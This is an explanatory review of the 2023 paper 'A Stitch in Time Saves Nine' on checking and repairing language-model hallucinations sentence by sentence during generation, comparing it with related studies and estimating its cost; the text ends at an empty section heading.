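# "A Stitch in Time Saves Nine": detecting and repairing language-model hallucinations during generation

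## Why correct a text while it is being written

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text that is sometimes false. Researchers call the false parts hallucinations. A person or a program can look for them once the text is complete. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (Varshney, Yao and colleagues, 2023) instead proposes checking each sentence as soon as the model has written it, and repairing it if it fails the check, before the model writes the next one.

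Neeraj Varshney, of Arizona State University, did the work during an internship at Tencent AI Lab with the lab's Wenlin Yao, Hongming Zhang, Jianshu Chen and Dong Yu. They posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 8 July 2023 and replaced it on 12 August with a version that adds experiments. The arXiv entry lists no journal or conference.

"A Stitch in Time Saves Nine" checks text during generation, though the same checks could be run on a finished article. It does so mainly because, in its data, once an article contains one false sentence, the sentences after it are more often false too. It is harder to establish whether the first error causes the later ones.

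### How a model writes, and what counts as an error

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With only three candidates and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities come to about 67%, 24% and 9%. The software then selects a token. A setting called temperature governs how much chance enters into the selection, and at temperature 0 the most probable token always wins. The chosen token joins the text, and the model computes the next set of logits from everything written so far. The probability that the model gave to the token it actually wrote is the token probability,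 and the method uses it to find doubtful phrases.

During generation, the model does not go back to revise what it has written. *From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) describes a related mismatch between training and use. In training, a model learns to continue reference text, but in use it continues its own output, including any mistakes. If it writes a wrong birthplace, that becomes part of the context in the same way a correct one would.

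Hallucination here means fluent text that is factually wrong or that no available evidence supports. Researchers often separate intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict a source, from extrinsic ones, which the source can neither confirm nor refute. In a small number of cases, Varshney and colleagues found nothing on the web for or against a sentence and marked it as an extrinsic hallucination, which adds to the hallucination count. *HAD* (2025), a later taxonomy, also includes unverifiable content, which it calls "fact fabrication", alongside claims that contradict known facts. Treating unverifiable claims as hallucinations is sensible for a reader who wants to rely on the text, though it can mislabel a claim that is true but obscure.

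### The loop in outline

The paper's illustration is an article about Rick Mahler, a baseball pitcher. The model's opening sentence has Mahler born in 1953 in Jupiter, Florida. The procedure picks out the phrases that carry checkable information, such as "pitcher", "1953" and "Jupiter, Florida", and uses the token probabilities to find the doubtful ones. For each of those, the model writes a yes/no question, a web search supplies evidence, and the model answers from that evidence. The year passes and the place fails. The model then rewrites the sentence with Austin, Texas as the birthplace, the new sentence goes into the prompt, and the model carries on from there as if it had written Austin all along. (The appendix has a different faulty Mahler sentence, with San Diego and 1956, so the illustration is probably a sketch of the method and not the log of a real run.)

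Correcting the finished text, called post-hoc correction, would also fix the birthplace. But a later sentence about a Florida childhood would already be written and would need its own repair. Varshney and colleagues also expect active correction to produce a more coherent article, since each new sentence follows from corrected ones. They did not measure this advantage, because they ran no post-hoc version for comparison. The main support for correcting early is therefore the evidence that errors spread.

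### The evidence from 150 articles

The researchers collected the data by asking text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3.5 series, to write an article about each of 150 topics, at temperature 0. Of these topics, 19% were from sport, 13% from music, and the rest from politics, film, history and other fields. To avoid obscure or ambiguous topics, they chose people from the longest fifth of the articles in WikiBio, a dataset of Wikipedia biographies, and the other topics from the longest Wikipedia articles.

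The authors then labelled the first five sentences of every article, 750 in all, as correct or hallucinated. They checked each sentence by searching the web, sometimes several times, and did the labelling themselves because they thought crowd workers could not do it reliably. They do not report how well the labellers agreed with each other.

In one of the paper's examples, an article on the science fiction writer Eleanor Arnason opens with three correct sentences about her career and books. The fourth sentence says she was born in Minneapolis, Minnesota, in 1942, and the fifth says she went to the University of Minnesota for a degree in English literature. The authors marked both sentences as hallucinations. The first mistake may have led to the second.

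For every sentence from the second to the fifth, they recorded whether it was wrong and whether any earlier sentence in the same article was wrong. That gives four cases:

| | An earlier sentence was wrong | No earlier sentence was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| This sentence is wrong | A | C |
| This sentence is right | B | D |

They drew four inferences from the counts:

- A is larger than B. After an earlier error, a sentence is wrong more often than right, and the gap widens as the article goes on.
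- A is larger than C. Hallucinated sentences occur more with an earlier error than without one.
- D is larger than C. With no earlier error, a sentence is right more often than wrong.
- D is larger than B. Correct sentences occur more without an earlier error than with one.

The finding depends on comparing A with B and D with C, because each comparison stays within one column of the table. Together they show that the error rate is above one half after an error and below one half otherwise. The other two comparisons are between columns, so if the bars in the paper's chart count sentences, these comparisons also depend on how many sentences had an error somewhere before them.

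Varshney and colleagues conclude from this that a hallucination "often results in further hallucinations". The data show that errors cluster within articles, but not why. Suppose that a model has learned a lot about half of the topics and gets 20% of sentences wrong there, that it has learned little about the other half and gets 80% wrong, and that no sentence influences the next. For the second sentence, A and D are then 34% of articles each, and B and C are 16% each. All four inferences hold. The error rate is 68% after a wrong first sentence and 32% after a right one, even though no error has caused another.

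Missing knowledge can explain the widening gap only if later sentences go into harder detail. The Arnason article seems to fit that pattern, with her best-known novel near the top and her early life further down. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to change the earlier text while keeping the topic the same, or find errors that missing knowledge cannot explain.

### Snowballing where the model has the facts

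In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tried to rule out missing knowledge as the cause of hallucinations. They built three sets of 500 yes/no questions, which asked whether a number is prime, whether any US senator has both represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. ChatGPT and GPT-4 opened with a bare yes or no more than 95% of the time. Their average accuracies were about 40% and 17%, respectively, and they justified their wrong answers with false claims. GPT-4, for instance, denied that 9677 is prime and gave its factors as 13 × 745.

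The researchers then asked the same model about each false claim in a fresh session. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. For example, when asked separately, GPT-4 did not accept 13 as a factor of 9677. The earlier commitment to "no" explains these rejected claims better than a gap in knowledge does.

The questions were designed to elicit errors, though. They require several steps of reasoning, but the model commits to a verdict in its first word, and a wrong verdict can only be justified with false claims. An encyclopaedic article doesn't open with a verdict. Zhang and colleagues hypothesized that the effect extends to open-ended text but did not test this.

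Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how planted errors affect a model's later accuracy. They gave models a dictionary that assigns a whole number to each of a set of common words and then, on each turn, a word whose value the model had to add to a running total. The prompt contained everything needed for the task. The researchers altered the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals was wrong, and they scored each new step on its own, so that a wrong total carried forward did not count as a new mistake. The more errors they planted, the lower the accuracy at turn 100. Larger models also showed this effect, but models that reason at length before answering did not. *Pigeonholing* (2026) likewise reports that a model's accuracy in a clean context poorly predicts its accuracy after exposure to mistakes.

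Errors in the context can therefore cause further errors. But both demonstrations come from problem-solving, and in Sinha and colleagues' experiments the context contained a long record of mistakes at the same task. One false sentence in a biography is a much weaker influence on the text that follows.

### Tests on factual prose

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured how unsupported claims cluster in long factual answers from Qwen3, a family of open models. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.28 times as likely to be unsupported when it followed an unsupported claim as when it followed a supported one. In a model with 8 billion parameters, it was 2.85 times as likely. When Chakrabarti kept only answers that contained both kinds of claim, which removes topics where the model gets everything right or everything wrong, the ratios fell to 1.08 and 1.71. This control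 removed well over half of the excess risk in the larger model, but it misses gaps in knowledge within a topic. Neighbouring claims often concern the same few years of a life, and a model may have learned little about those years.

Chakrabarti also used a stronger model to steer word choice after a first error, and unsupported claims after that point fell by 35% to 74%. The first error stayed in the text, so the result shows that later errors can be prevented, but not how many of them the first error caused.

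Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the test closest to Varshney and colleagues' setting in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. They had GPT-4o write biographies, falsified details in the first sentence, and let the model continue from the altered version. The topic stays the same and only the earlier text changes, a control that the 150-article comparison lacks.

| Share of facts supported | Original first sentence | Falsified first sentence |
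|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 97.08% | 82.95% |
| Second sentence | 92.01% | 91.50% |
| All sentences after the first | 90.79% | 91.17% |

The second sentence got worse by half a percentage point, and the rest of the biography got no worse. Zhao and colleagues also measured the correlation between errors at different points in a text, relative to that text's own average. They found a weak correlation of about 0.1 between neighbouring facts and no reliable correlation between facts further apart. To explain why accuracy declines over a long text, they favour "facts exhaustion", in which the model first uses the facts it is more likely to get right and is then left with details it is less likely to get right. Consistent with this, biographies that split their length between two topics were 2 to 3 points more accurate than biographies that used the same length for one.

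This result counts against the strong version of the claim that errors spread, but the test was mild. The example in the paper changes Harrison Ford's date of birth by a year and a day, and it is hard to think of a later sentence that would depend on that.

Sadi and colleagues ran the reverse experiment, repairing the first error. They collected 111 answers in which one of three models stated a wrong fact and then built on it, replaced the wrong fact with the right one, and had the model continue. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. This is weaker support for early repair than it appears, because replacing the wrong fact with a different wrong fact worked about as well. With the different wrong fact, 60.8% of answers had no later error, compared with 54.6% with the correct fact, a difference well within chance.

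The selection of cases explains part of the drop. The researchers chose answers in which an error was followed by a claim built on it, so almost any change to the text was likely to improve them. These models also rarely knew the right answer, unlike the models Zhang and colleagues tested. When asked the question again on its own, they answered correctly in 2 of 111 cases.

None of these tests used text-davinci-003, which was wrong far more often than GPT-4o, so the size of the effect in the 150 articles remains unknown. A false sentence is worth fixing whether or not it affects the next one, but the advantage of fixing it early depends on whether errors spread. That advantage is probably largest for errors that determine what an article is about. In one of Varshney and colleagues' examples, the model described William J. Flanagan, Jr., a retired admiral, as the founder of a financial services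 firm. After an error like that, the model has to invent a whole career, which it would not have to do after getting a birthday slightly wrong.

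## How a sentence is scored, checked and repaired

Varshney and colleagues divide the work on each sentence into small steps, because earlier research had found that models do better on a hard task when it is split into parts. The model that wrote the sentence carries out each step in response to a short prompt, except for the web search and the calculation of the confidence scores, which happen outside the model. The researchers tried special-purpose tools for some steps, but preferred prompting because it needs no second model.

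### Picking out the key concepts

A sentence's key concepts are the phrases in it that can be checked. The sentences in the study had 3.3 key concepts on average, most of them one or two words long.

The researchers first tried an entity extraction model, which recognises names, places and dates. In a test sentence describing John Russell Reynolds as an English physician and neurologist who had contributed to neurology, it found "John Russell Reynolds" and "English" but missed both professions. A keyword extraction model found the professions, but it also returned "field" and "significant contributions", which give the later steps little to check. Its training data, 500 broadcast news stories, may explain the extra phrases. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, its developers list the large number of marked keyphrases as a limitation and advise against using the model on other kinds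 of text.

Varshney and colleagues chose to ask the language model for all the important keyphrases in the sentence, separated by commas. For the Reynolds sentence, it returned the name, the nationality, the two professions and "neurology". They support this choice with a handful of examples like this one. They write in the main text that prompting finds all the important concepts, but in the appendix that it finds most of them, and they give no miss rate. Missed concepts matter because no later step checks them.

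### Turning token probabilities into one score

A concept can consist of several tokens, each with its own probability, and the procedure needs a single number for the whole phrase. For a concept with token probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the researchers compared three confidence scores:

- average: (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n
- normalised product: (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)
- minimum: the smallest of p₁, p₂, …, pₙ

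The root in the normalised product is there to make long and short concepts comparable. Without it, every extra token would lower the score.

"A Stitch in Time Saves Nine" chooses the minimum token probability over the average and the normalised product, and gives the example of a model that is unsure who the US president is. The model's doubt shows up at "Joe". Once it has written "Joe", "Biden" follows almost automatically and gets a high probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Joe" has a probability of 0.30 and "Biden" 0.99. The average is then 0.645, the normalised product 0.545 and the minimum 0.30. If the procedure checked every concept that scored below 0.5, it would check this name only if it used the minimum. In longer phrases, the average and the normalised product can hide the doubt even more. With three more tokens at 0.99, the average rises to 0.85 and the normalised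 product to 0.78, while the minimum stays at 0.30.

The minimum has the opposite weakness. A long phrase has more chances to contain one improbable token, even if all of it is true. A low probability may also only mean that the model could have used another correct word, such as "doctor" instead of "physician".

To compare scores like these, researchers use precision and recall. Recall is the share of wrong items that a detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged items that are wrong. Changing the detector's threshold trades one for the other. The precision-recall curve plots this trade-off, and the area under the curve (AUC) summarizes it in one number, where 1 is perfect. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) explains that a detector that flags at random gets an area equal to the share of wrong items in the data, so an area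 of 0.6 can be good on one dataset and no better than chance on another.

On the concepts that Varshney and colleagues labelled by hand, the minimum had the largest precision-recall AUC of the three scores, but they do not report the values. An independent test on the same GPT-3.5 model gave a less one-sided result. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) labelled 1,908 sentences from generated Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and scored each sentence over all its tokens. They averaged the logarithms of the token probabilities, which ranks sentences in the same order as the normalised product.

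| Precision-recall AUC for finding | Random flagging | Average of logarithms | Least likely token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences with any error | 0.730 | 0.832 | 0.875 |
| Entirely false sentences, leaving out passages that are false throughout | 0.297 | 0.389 | 0.359 |
| Correct sentences | 0.270 | 0.540 | 0.505 |

Scoring a sentence by its least likely token worked best for finding sentences with any error, the task closest to Varshney and colleagues' own, and came second on the other two tasks. This makes it a reasonable choice for their purpose, but not a better measure of a model's confidence in general.

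### How much the score reveals

Varshney and colleagues scored each sentence by the lowest probability among the tokens of its key concepts. This gave a precision-recall AUC of 0.623, compared with 0.568 when they used every token in the sentence. Since 47.5% of the sentences were wrong, random flagging would give about 0.475, so using only the concepts raises the margin over chance from about 0.09 to 0.15. That makes sense, because probability can be split between phrasings such as "famous for" and "best known for" that state the same fact.

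Even so, 0.623 is much closer to chance than to 1. On average, wrong concepts had probabilities only about 0.15 lower than right ones. With a gap that small, many wrong concepts probably score higher than many right ones, and no threshold will separate them cleanly.

Varshney and colleagues call the score a signal, not a guarantee, and use it only to decide which concepts to check. If a model's provider does not release token probabilities, they suggest working without the score and checking every concept, or choosing some by a rule of thumb. They do not state the threshold they used in the full procedure, so it isn't clear how many concepts went unchecked.

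### Asking and answering the question

For each doubtful concept, the researchers prompt the model to write a yes/no question that tests whether the sentence has that concept right. For "1820" in a sentence about Reynolds, the model wrote "Was John Russell Reynolds born in 1820?" The researchers also tried a ready-made question generation tool and considered open questions such as "What year was John Russell Reynolds born?" They chose yes/no questions because the answers are easier to check, without the further step of comparing an open answer with the sentence.

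Some of these questions check more than one fact. The question for "University of London" is whether Reynolds studied medicine at the University of London, so a "no" could mean that the subject or the university is wrong.

Some evidence favours open questions. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had a model draft a list, write and answer questions about each entry from memory, and then revise the list. When the model answered every question in a separate prompt, the precision of the final list was 0.22 with open questions and 0.19 with yes/no questions. When it wrote the questions and answers in a single pass, both kinds gave 0.15. The difference is small and the test had only 55 list questions. But the researchers also noticed that, in a few examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with a yes/no question whether the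 fact in it was right or wrong.

This tendency should matter less when the model is given evidence. Varshney and colleagues get the evidence from the Bing search API, because the web covers more topics than a fixed collection of documents and is less likely to be out of date. They then give the model the search results and the question, and instruct it to answer yes or no based on those results. The prompt has no option for inconclusive results, so if the search finds nothing about a true but obscure detail, the model will probably answer "no" and the sentence will go to repair.

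The alternative to searching is self-inquiry, in which the model answers the question from memory. This uses fewer resources, but the model's memory can be out of date, and the researchers knew of no reliable way to retrieve what it contains.

"A Stitch in Time Saves Nine" gives another reason for working concept by concept. A sentence can make several claims, and the paper says nobody can check them all at once. Manakul and colleagues' results suggest that this is too strong. They gave a language model the first paragraph of the subject's Wikipedia article and asked whether it supported a whole generated sentence. The answers had a precision-recall AUC of 0.936 for finding sentences with an error, against 0.730 for random flagging. But their model was given the right article, which a web search has to find. Separating the concepts probably helps more with writing a good search query than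 with judging the result.

### Why the least confident concept goes first

The procedure checks the doubtful concepts one at a time, starting with the lowest confidence score, and stops at the first failure, because one failed concept is enough to send the whole sentence to repair. Checking the lowest-scoring concepts first makes an early failure more likely. For example, if the birthplace in a sentence is wrong and has the lowest score, the procedure needs only one search.

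A correct sentence gets no such saving, because every doubtful concept in it has to be checked. Checking the concepts in parallel would save time, but Varshney and colleagues tested only the sequential version, on the grounds that not every machine can run several threads at once.

Stopping early also limits the evidence available for the repair. The procedure has searched only for the concepts it has reached, so if the sentence contains a second error, the model may have to fix it without any evidence about it.

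### What the checks caught

To test detection on its own, the researchers checked every key concept in the labelled sentences and flagged a sentence if any of its concepts failed.

| | Wrong items flagged (recall) | Flagged items really wrong (precision) | Correct items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts, web search | 87.7% | 58.2% | 31.7% |
| Concepts, self-inquiry | 45.9% | 48.0% | 25.0% |
| Sentences, web search | 86.0% | 61.8% | 48.0% |
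| Sentences, self-inquiry | 63.8% | 59.9% | 38.6% |

The recall of about 88% in the paper's abstract is the concept-level figure for web search, measured without the low-confidence filter. Adding the filter can only lower recall, because a wrong concept with a high score would never reach the search. An appendix chart plots recall at different probability thresholds, and web search is ahead of self-inquiry at all of them, but readers can't find the full procedure's recall on the chart without knowing which threshold that procedure used.

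Web search finds most errors but also raises many false alarms. At these rates, across all 750 sentences, the check would flag about 306 of the 356 wrong sentences and 189 of the 394 correct ones. The false positive rate is higher for sentences than for concepts because a correct sentence is flagged if any one of its several checks goes wrong.

Self-inquiry missed more than half of the wrong concepts. The figures imply that about 33% of the concepts were wrong and that self-inquiry rejected about 32%. The model answered "no" about as often as it should have, but it often rejected correct concepts, so the missed errors seem to come more from missing knowledge than from a habit of agreeing.

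Models can sometimes do better than this from memory. In another test by Dhuliawala and colleagues, only about 17% of the entries in a model's lists were correct, but the model correctly answered about 70% of the separate, open questions about those entries, such as where a politician was born.

### Rewriting the sentence

In the repair prompt, the researchers tell the model that the sentence contains information that cannot be verified from the evidence, and ask it to correct that information and write a new sentence based on the evidence. They do not name the concept that failed, so the model has to find the error again and is free to change everything else. The researchers mention that the prompt for the next sentence could include the retrieved evidence as well as the repaired sentence.

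Some repairs changed more than the error. In one case, the model wrote that the actor Marshall Manesh had appeared in *How I Met Your Mother* and *The Middle*. When repairing the sentence, it removed *The Middle*, in which he had no role, but also added five other shows. The researchers marked the result as correct. However, it contains more claims than the original, and the procedure as they describe it does not check repaired sentences again.

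They tested repair on sentences that had failed the web search check:

| Before repair | After repair | Share of flagged sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 40.81% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30.04% |
| Right | Right | 28.26% |
| Right | Wrong | 0.89% |

Repair fixed 57.6% of the flagged sentences that really were wrong and made 3.06% of the false positives wrong. The abstract's claim that repair "does not introduce new hallucinations" even for false positives is therefore not quite true, although the damage is small. If 48% of correct sentences go to repair and 3% of those come out wrong, repair spoils about 1.5% of all correct sentences.

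This low figure is the main justification for a check with so many false alarms. Varshney and colleagues emphasise recall over precision because an unnecessary repair rarely does harm. But they measured only whether the new sentence was true, not how often a rewrite dropped a correct detail or turned to something less relevant.

The two tests also differ in precision. In the repair table, 71% of the flagged sentences were wrong before repair, compared with 62% in the detection table. Varshney and colleagues do not explain the difference. They may have repaired only sentences with a low-confidence concept, which would tend to raise precision, or they may have used a different sample.

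Many of the failed repairs were incomplete. For example, the model had written that the motorcycle racer Freddie Frith "was born in London in 1929" and began racing in 1951. Frith was born in Grimsby in 1909 and began racing in 1930. The repair corrected the place and year of birth, but dated the start of his career to 1935, with a win in the Junior Manx Grand Prix. Frith did win that race in 1935, but he had already come third in it in 1930. The model seems to have found the 1935 win in the evidence and wrongly used it as the start of his career.

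A repair can also make a sentence internally inconsistent. The model generated the claim that Matthew Aylmer, a naval officer, joined the Royal Navy in 1790 and fought in the French Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars. The repair changed the first part to say that he joined as a lieutenant in 1678, but kept the claim that he fought in both wars, which took place more than a century later.

In another failure, the repaired sentence was true but about someone else. Asked for an article on Harry S. Kennedy, the model wrote that Kennedy was the 35th president of the United States. The evidence was about John F. Kennedy, and the repair changed the name to match. Varshney and colleagues count this as a failure because the sentence is off topic. Because the repair happens during generation, the model may well go on to write about John F. Kennedy, whereas the same repair in a finished article would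 affect only one sentence.

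## What the whole procedure achieved and what it cost

When Varshney and colleagues ran the whole procedure on GPT-3.5's articles, the share of hallucinated sentences fell from 47.5% to 14.5%, or from about 356 sentences to 109. They measured this on the first five sentences of each of 150 articles. They also ran three smaller tests, one with another model and two with questions instead of articles.

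| Share wrong | Size of test | Model alone | Model given search results | Full procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles, GPT-3.5 | 750 sentences | 47.5% | not tested | 14.5% |
| Articles, Vicuna-13B | 50 sentences | 56% | not tested | 18% |
| Multi-step questions, GPT-3.5 | 50 questions | 54% | 38% | 26% |
| False-premise questions, GPT-3.5 | 50 questions | 100%, by selection | 76% | 24% (a variant) |

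### The articles

A fall of 33 percentage points over 750 sentences is far too large to be chance. Every type of error the researchers counted became less common: wrong dates, wrong numbers, other factual errors, sentences unrelated to the topic, and sentences for which they found no evidence. The researchers labelled the sentences themselves and don't mention hiding which system had written each one. That leaves room for bias in borderline cases, but hardly enough to explain a fall this large.

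*A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* did not measure how informative the articles were. A sentence that wandered off the topic counted as an error, but a vague sentence counted as correct, so five bland statements would have scored perfectly. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained one model with five methods that are meant to make models more accurate. One method produced biographies padded with true but irrelevant claims, and another shrank long answers to a single word. When the researchers stopped counting irrelevant claims, the measured accuracy of the methods that produced long text fell by 4 to 15 points. Those methods retrain the model rather than repair its text, but a repair step could also raise an accuracy score by padding the text with irrelevant claims or by cutting most of it.

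An error rate per sentence also looks better than one per article. If each of n sentences has an independent probability p of being wrong, the chance that a text contains at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For five sentences at 14.5%, that is 54%. Errors cluster, so the real share of repaired articles with a false sentence near the top was probably lower. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, found the same gap with much better models. Four AI agents wrote 1,440 memos from company filings. The filings contradicted fewer than 2% of the claims, but between 37% and 41% of each agent's memos contained at least one contradicted claim.

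In a test on ten topics with Vicuna-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters, the procedure reduced the number of wrong sentences from 28 to 9 out of 50. Ten articles are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely. But Vicuna carried out every step itself, from picking the key concepts to writing the repair, so the steps do not seem to require a particularly strong model.

### Multi-step questions and false premises

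HotpotQA is a set of questions that a model can answer only by combining facts. One asks where the mortgage company founded by Dan Gilbert has its headquarters. The model first has to identify the company, Quicken Loans, and then its city, Detroit. If it names the wrong company, it will probably get the city wrong too, so questions like this are a natural case for correcting each step before the next.

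On 50 such questions, GPT-3.5 was wrong 54% of the time, and 50% with worked examples in the prompt. Its error rate was 38% when it was given the results of a web search for the question, and 26% with worked examples and the full procedure applied to each step. The last two figures differ by only six questions, which could be chance. The full procedure also ran more searches, each aimed at one fact, so any improvement could have come from either the timing of the corrections or the extra evidence.

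For the last test, the researchers collected 50 questions with a false assumption, such as "Why are golf balls bigger than basketballs?" They kept only questions that GPT-3.5 answered wrongly, so its 100% error rate is a result of the selection. In this test, the system searches the web for the question, asks the model whether its assumptions are correct according to the results, and has the model rewrite the question if they are not. Unlike the earlier procedure, this one does not use key concepts or token probabilities.

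Search results alone did not help much. The model still got 76% of the questions wrong, and explained, for instance, that golf balls are bigger because they need to be heavier and denser. After the extra step, it got 24% wrong, so it apparently needed an explicit prompt to test the assumption even when it had the evidence. Some rewrites missed the point. For example, a question about why tigers' eggs are bigger than chickens' eggs became one about breeds of chicken. The researchers also tried 50 matching questions with true assumptions, and the system reworded six without changing their meaning. These results are useful evidence for explicit checking, but they have no bearing on the confidence score or on correcting a text while the model writes it.

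### What post-hoc repair might have left

Varshney and colleagues ran no post-hoc version, but their component rates allow a rough estimate of what one would have achieved, although the estimate is not theirs. Suppose that a system checks each sentence of a finished article once, and that the rates from the separate tests carry over. The check catches 86.0% of wrong sentences, and repair fixes 57.6% of those. The check also flags 48.0% of correct sentences, and repair spoils 3.1% of those. The share of wrong sentences left at the end is

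47.5 × (1 − 0.860 × 0.576) + 52.5 × 0.480 × 0.031 ≈ 24.0 + 0.8 ≈ 25%

The reported 14.5% is about ten points lower. Better detection cannot explain the difference, because repair at the same success rate would leave 20% even if the check caught every wrong sentence. The confidence filter in the full run can only have let more errors through. So either repair succeeded more often in the full run, about 83% of the time by the same formula, or the model made fewer errors in its drafts. Fewer draft errors could explain the whole difference only if the error rate of newly drafted sentences fell from 47.5% to about 27%.

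That would fit the idea that early repair prevents later errors, but prevention would need to have a large effect. It cannot help the first sentence of an article, and in the test by Zhao and colleagues, falsifying the first sentence of a biography hardly affected the rest.

The retrieved evidence may also have helped, if the full run included it in the prompt for the next sentence. Varshney and colleagues don't make clear whether it did. If so, the model was writing partly from web pages, which would make it more accurate whether or not its earlier sentences had been wrong. Error rates by sentence position would have helped separate these explanations, but the paper gives only the overall figure. More successful repair should lower the error rate in the first sentence as well, while prevention and added evidence can help only from the second sentence onwards.

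### EVER and two post-hoc methods

Kang, Ni and Yao (2023), in *EVER*, built a close successor and did compare it with post-hoc methods. EVER also writes, checks and repairs one sentence at a time, but it checks every key concept, with no probability filter. For each concept, the model can answer true, false or "not enough information". EVER then rechecks the repaired sentence, and if it still finds no support for a claim in a biography, it marks the sentence as "not sure".

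The researchers tested the procedure on biographies of 183 people and scored the results with FActScore, which splits a text into single facts and gives the percentage that a reference source supports. One of the post-hoc methods was RARR, which Luyu Gao and colleagues published in 2022. RARR searches for evidence about a finished text and edits the unsupported parts, while trying to leave the rest unchanged.

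| FActScore | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 36.8 | 40.3 | 71.8 |
| RARR, using search | 37.8 | 41.5 | 74.3 |
| EVER, checking from the model's memory | 46.7 | 47.5 | 75.2 |
| EVER, checking with search | 76.9 | 79.5 | 94.5 |
| Search before writing, no checks | 79.4 | 79.9 | 92.7 |
| Search before writing, then EVER | 86.4 | 87.3 | 95.8 |

With GPT-3.5 Turbo, EVER scored 94.5 and RARR 74.3. Correcting early may not explain the whole 20-point lead, because the two methods differ in more than timing. RARR is designed to preserve the original text, whereas EVER rewrites the whole sentence if it finds no evidence for a claim. RARR is also a weak example of post-hoc correction, since it raised the score by only 2.5 points and EVER scored higher even without any search. Kang and colleagues had also adapted RARR's code to a different search engine and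 different models, which may have reduced its accuracy.

Dhuliawala and colleagues' Chain-of-Verification is more similar to EVER. Like EVER without search, it relies on the model's memory to check the answer, but only after drafting all of it. With Llama 65B and no search, Chain-of-Verification scored 71.4 and EVER scored 72.9, compared with 55.9 for the model given only examples. Kang and colleagues took the Chain-of-Verification score from that method's paper instead of running it themselves. In their tests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, EVER's score varied between 93.8 and 95.2 with extra rounds of repair and showed no clear trend, so its 1.5-point lead over Chain-of-Verification may mean little.

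Kang and colleagues report a similar margin on 500 HotpotQA questions. EVER gave exactly the right answer to 42.3%, compared with 40.3% for CRITIC, a method that corrects a chain of reasoning as a whole. They think step-by-step correction is the likely reason. Here too they took CRITIC's figure from its own paper. They did not test the effect of timing, which would require running EVER's own checks and repairs on finished biographies with the same model and search engine.

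The comparison with searching before writing matters more in practice. When GPT-3.5 Turbo had search results in its prompt from the start, it scored 92.7 without any checks, nearly as high as with EVER. Both Llama models did slightly better this way than with EVER's checks. Adding the checks to an early search still raised scores by about 3 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 7 for the Llama models. Varshney and colleagues did not try an early search for their articles, so it might have achieved an unknown part of their 33-point improvement with much less work.

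### Counting the calls

Varshney and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure takes more computation than running the model alone, but they give no running times or token counts. The number of model calls per sentence can be worked out from the steps. The model writes a draft and lists the key concepts, which takes two calls. Each concept checked then takes one call to write a question, one web search and one call to answer the question. A sentence with k checked concepts therefore takes 2 + 2k calls and k searches, plus one call if it needs repair.

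| One sentence | Model calls | Searches |
|---|---|---|
| No concept has low confidence | 2 | 0 |
| The first concept checked fails | 5, with repair | 1 |
| All 3.27 concepts pass | 8.5 | 3.3 |
| The last of 3.27 concepts fails | 9.5, with repair | 3.3 |

Sentences contain 3.27 key concepts on average, so checking every concept in a five-sentence text would take about 43 model calls and 16 searches before any repairs. The unaided model can write the same text in one call. The number of calls is only a rough guide to the cost, because a yes/no answer is one word long but the model has to read the search results first.

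The confidence filter saves the most calls and searches when the model's confidence is high. If half of the concepts score above the threshold, the procedure needs about 5.3 calls and 1.6 searches per sentence. The actual saving is unknown without the threshold value used in the full run. Because the procedure stops at the first failure, an obviously wrong sentence can take fewer calls and searches than a correct one, even with the repair.

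Parallel checks shorten the wait without reducing the work. If the system checks 3.27 concepts one after another, a sentence takes about 12 sequential steps, counting searches. If it checks them all at once, this falls to five steps, or six with a repair. But the system then can't save work by stopping early, because it has already started every search. Smaller models would use less compute per call, and the Vicuna result gives some reason to think they could do the job, though they might miss more of the key concepts.

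Correcting during generation also causes a delay that none of these measures removes. The model cannot start a sentence until the system has finished with the one before, so a five-sentence text takes 25 to 30 steps in sequence, even with parallel checks. If the system waited until the text was finished, it could check every sentence at the same time and would need only about six. If the timing of the repairs makes little difference to accuracy, correcting during generation is not worth the delay.

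Kang and colleagues report that, with GPT-3.5 Turbo, EVER took an average of 142 seconds per biography when it checked with search, compared with 211 seconds for RARR, a comparable method. EVER took 115 seconds when the model also had search results before writing, presumably because fewer sentences then needed repair. They attribute EVER's speed to short prompts and parallel checks. They give no time for the model alone, so their results don't show how much time EVER adds.

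Varshney and colleagues defend the extra computation by arguing that reliability matters more than efficiency if people are to use language models widely, and that computing is improving fast. They add that developers were already building much larger and more expensive models, such as Google's PaLM with 540 billion parameters, to improve performance. This is a reasonable case for using more computation to improve accuracy, but a weaker one for running dozens of checks, since a search before writing may bring most of the benefit.

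### Error rates in newer models

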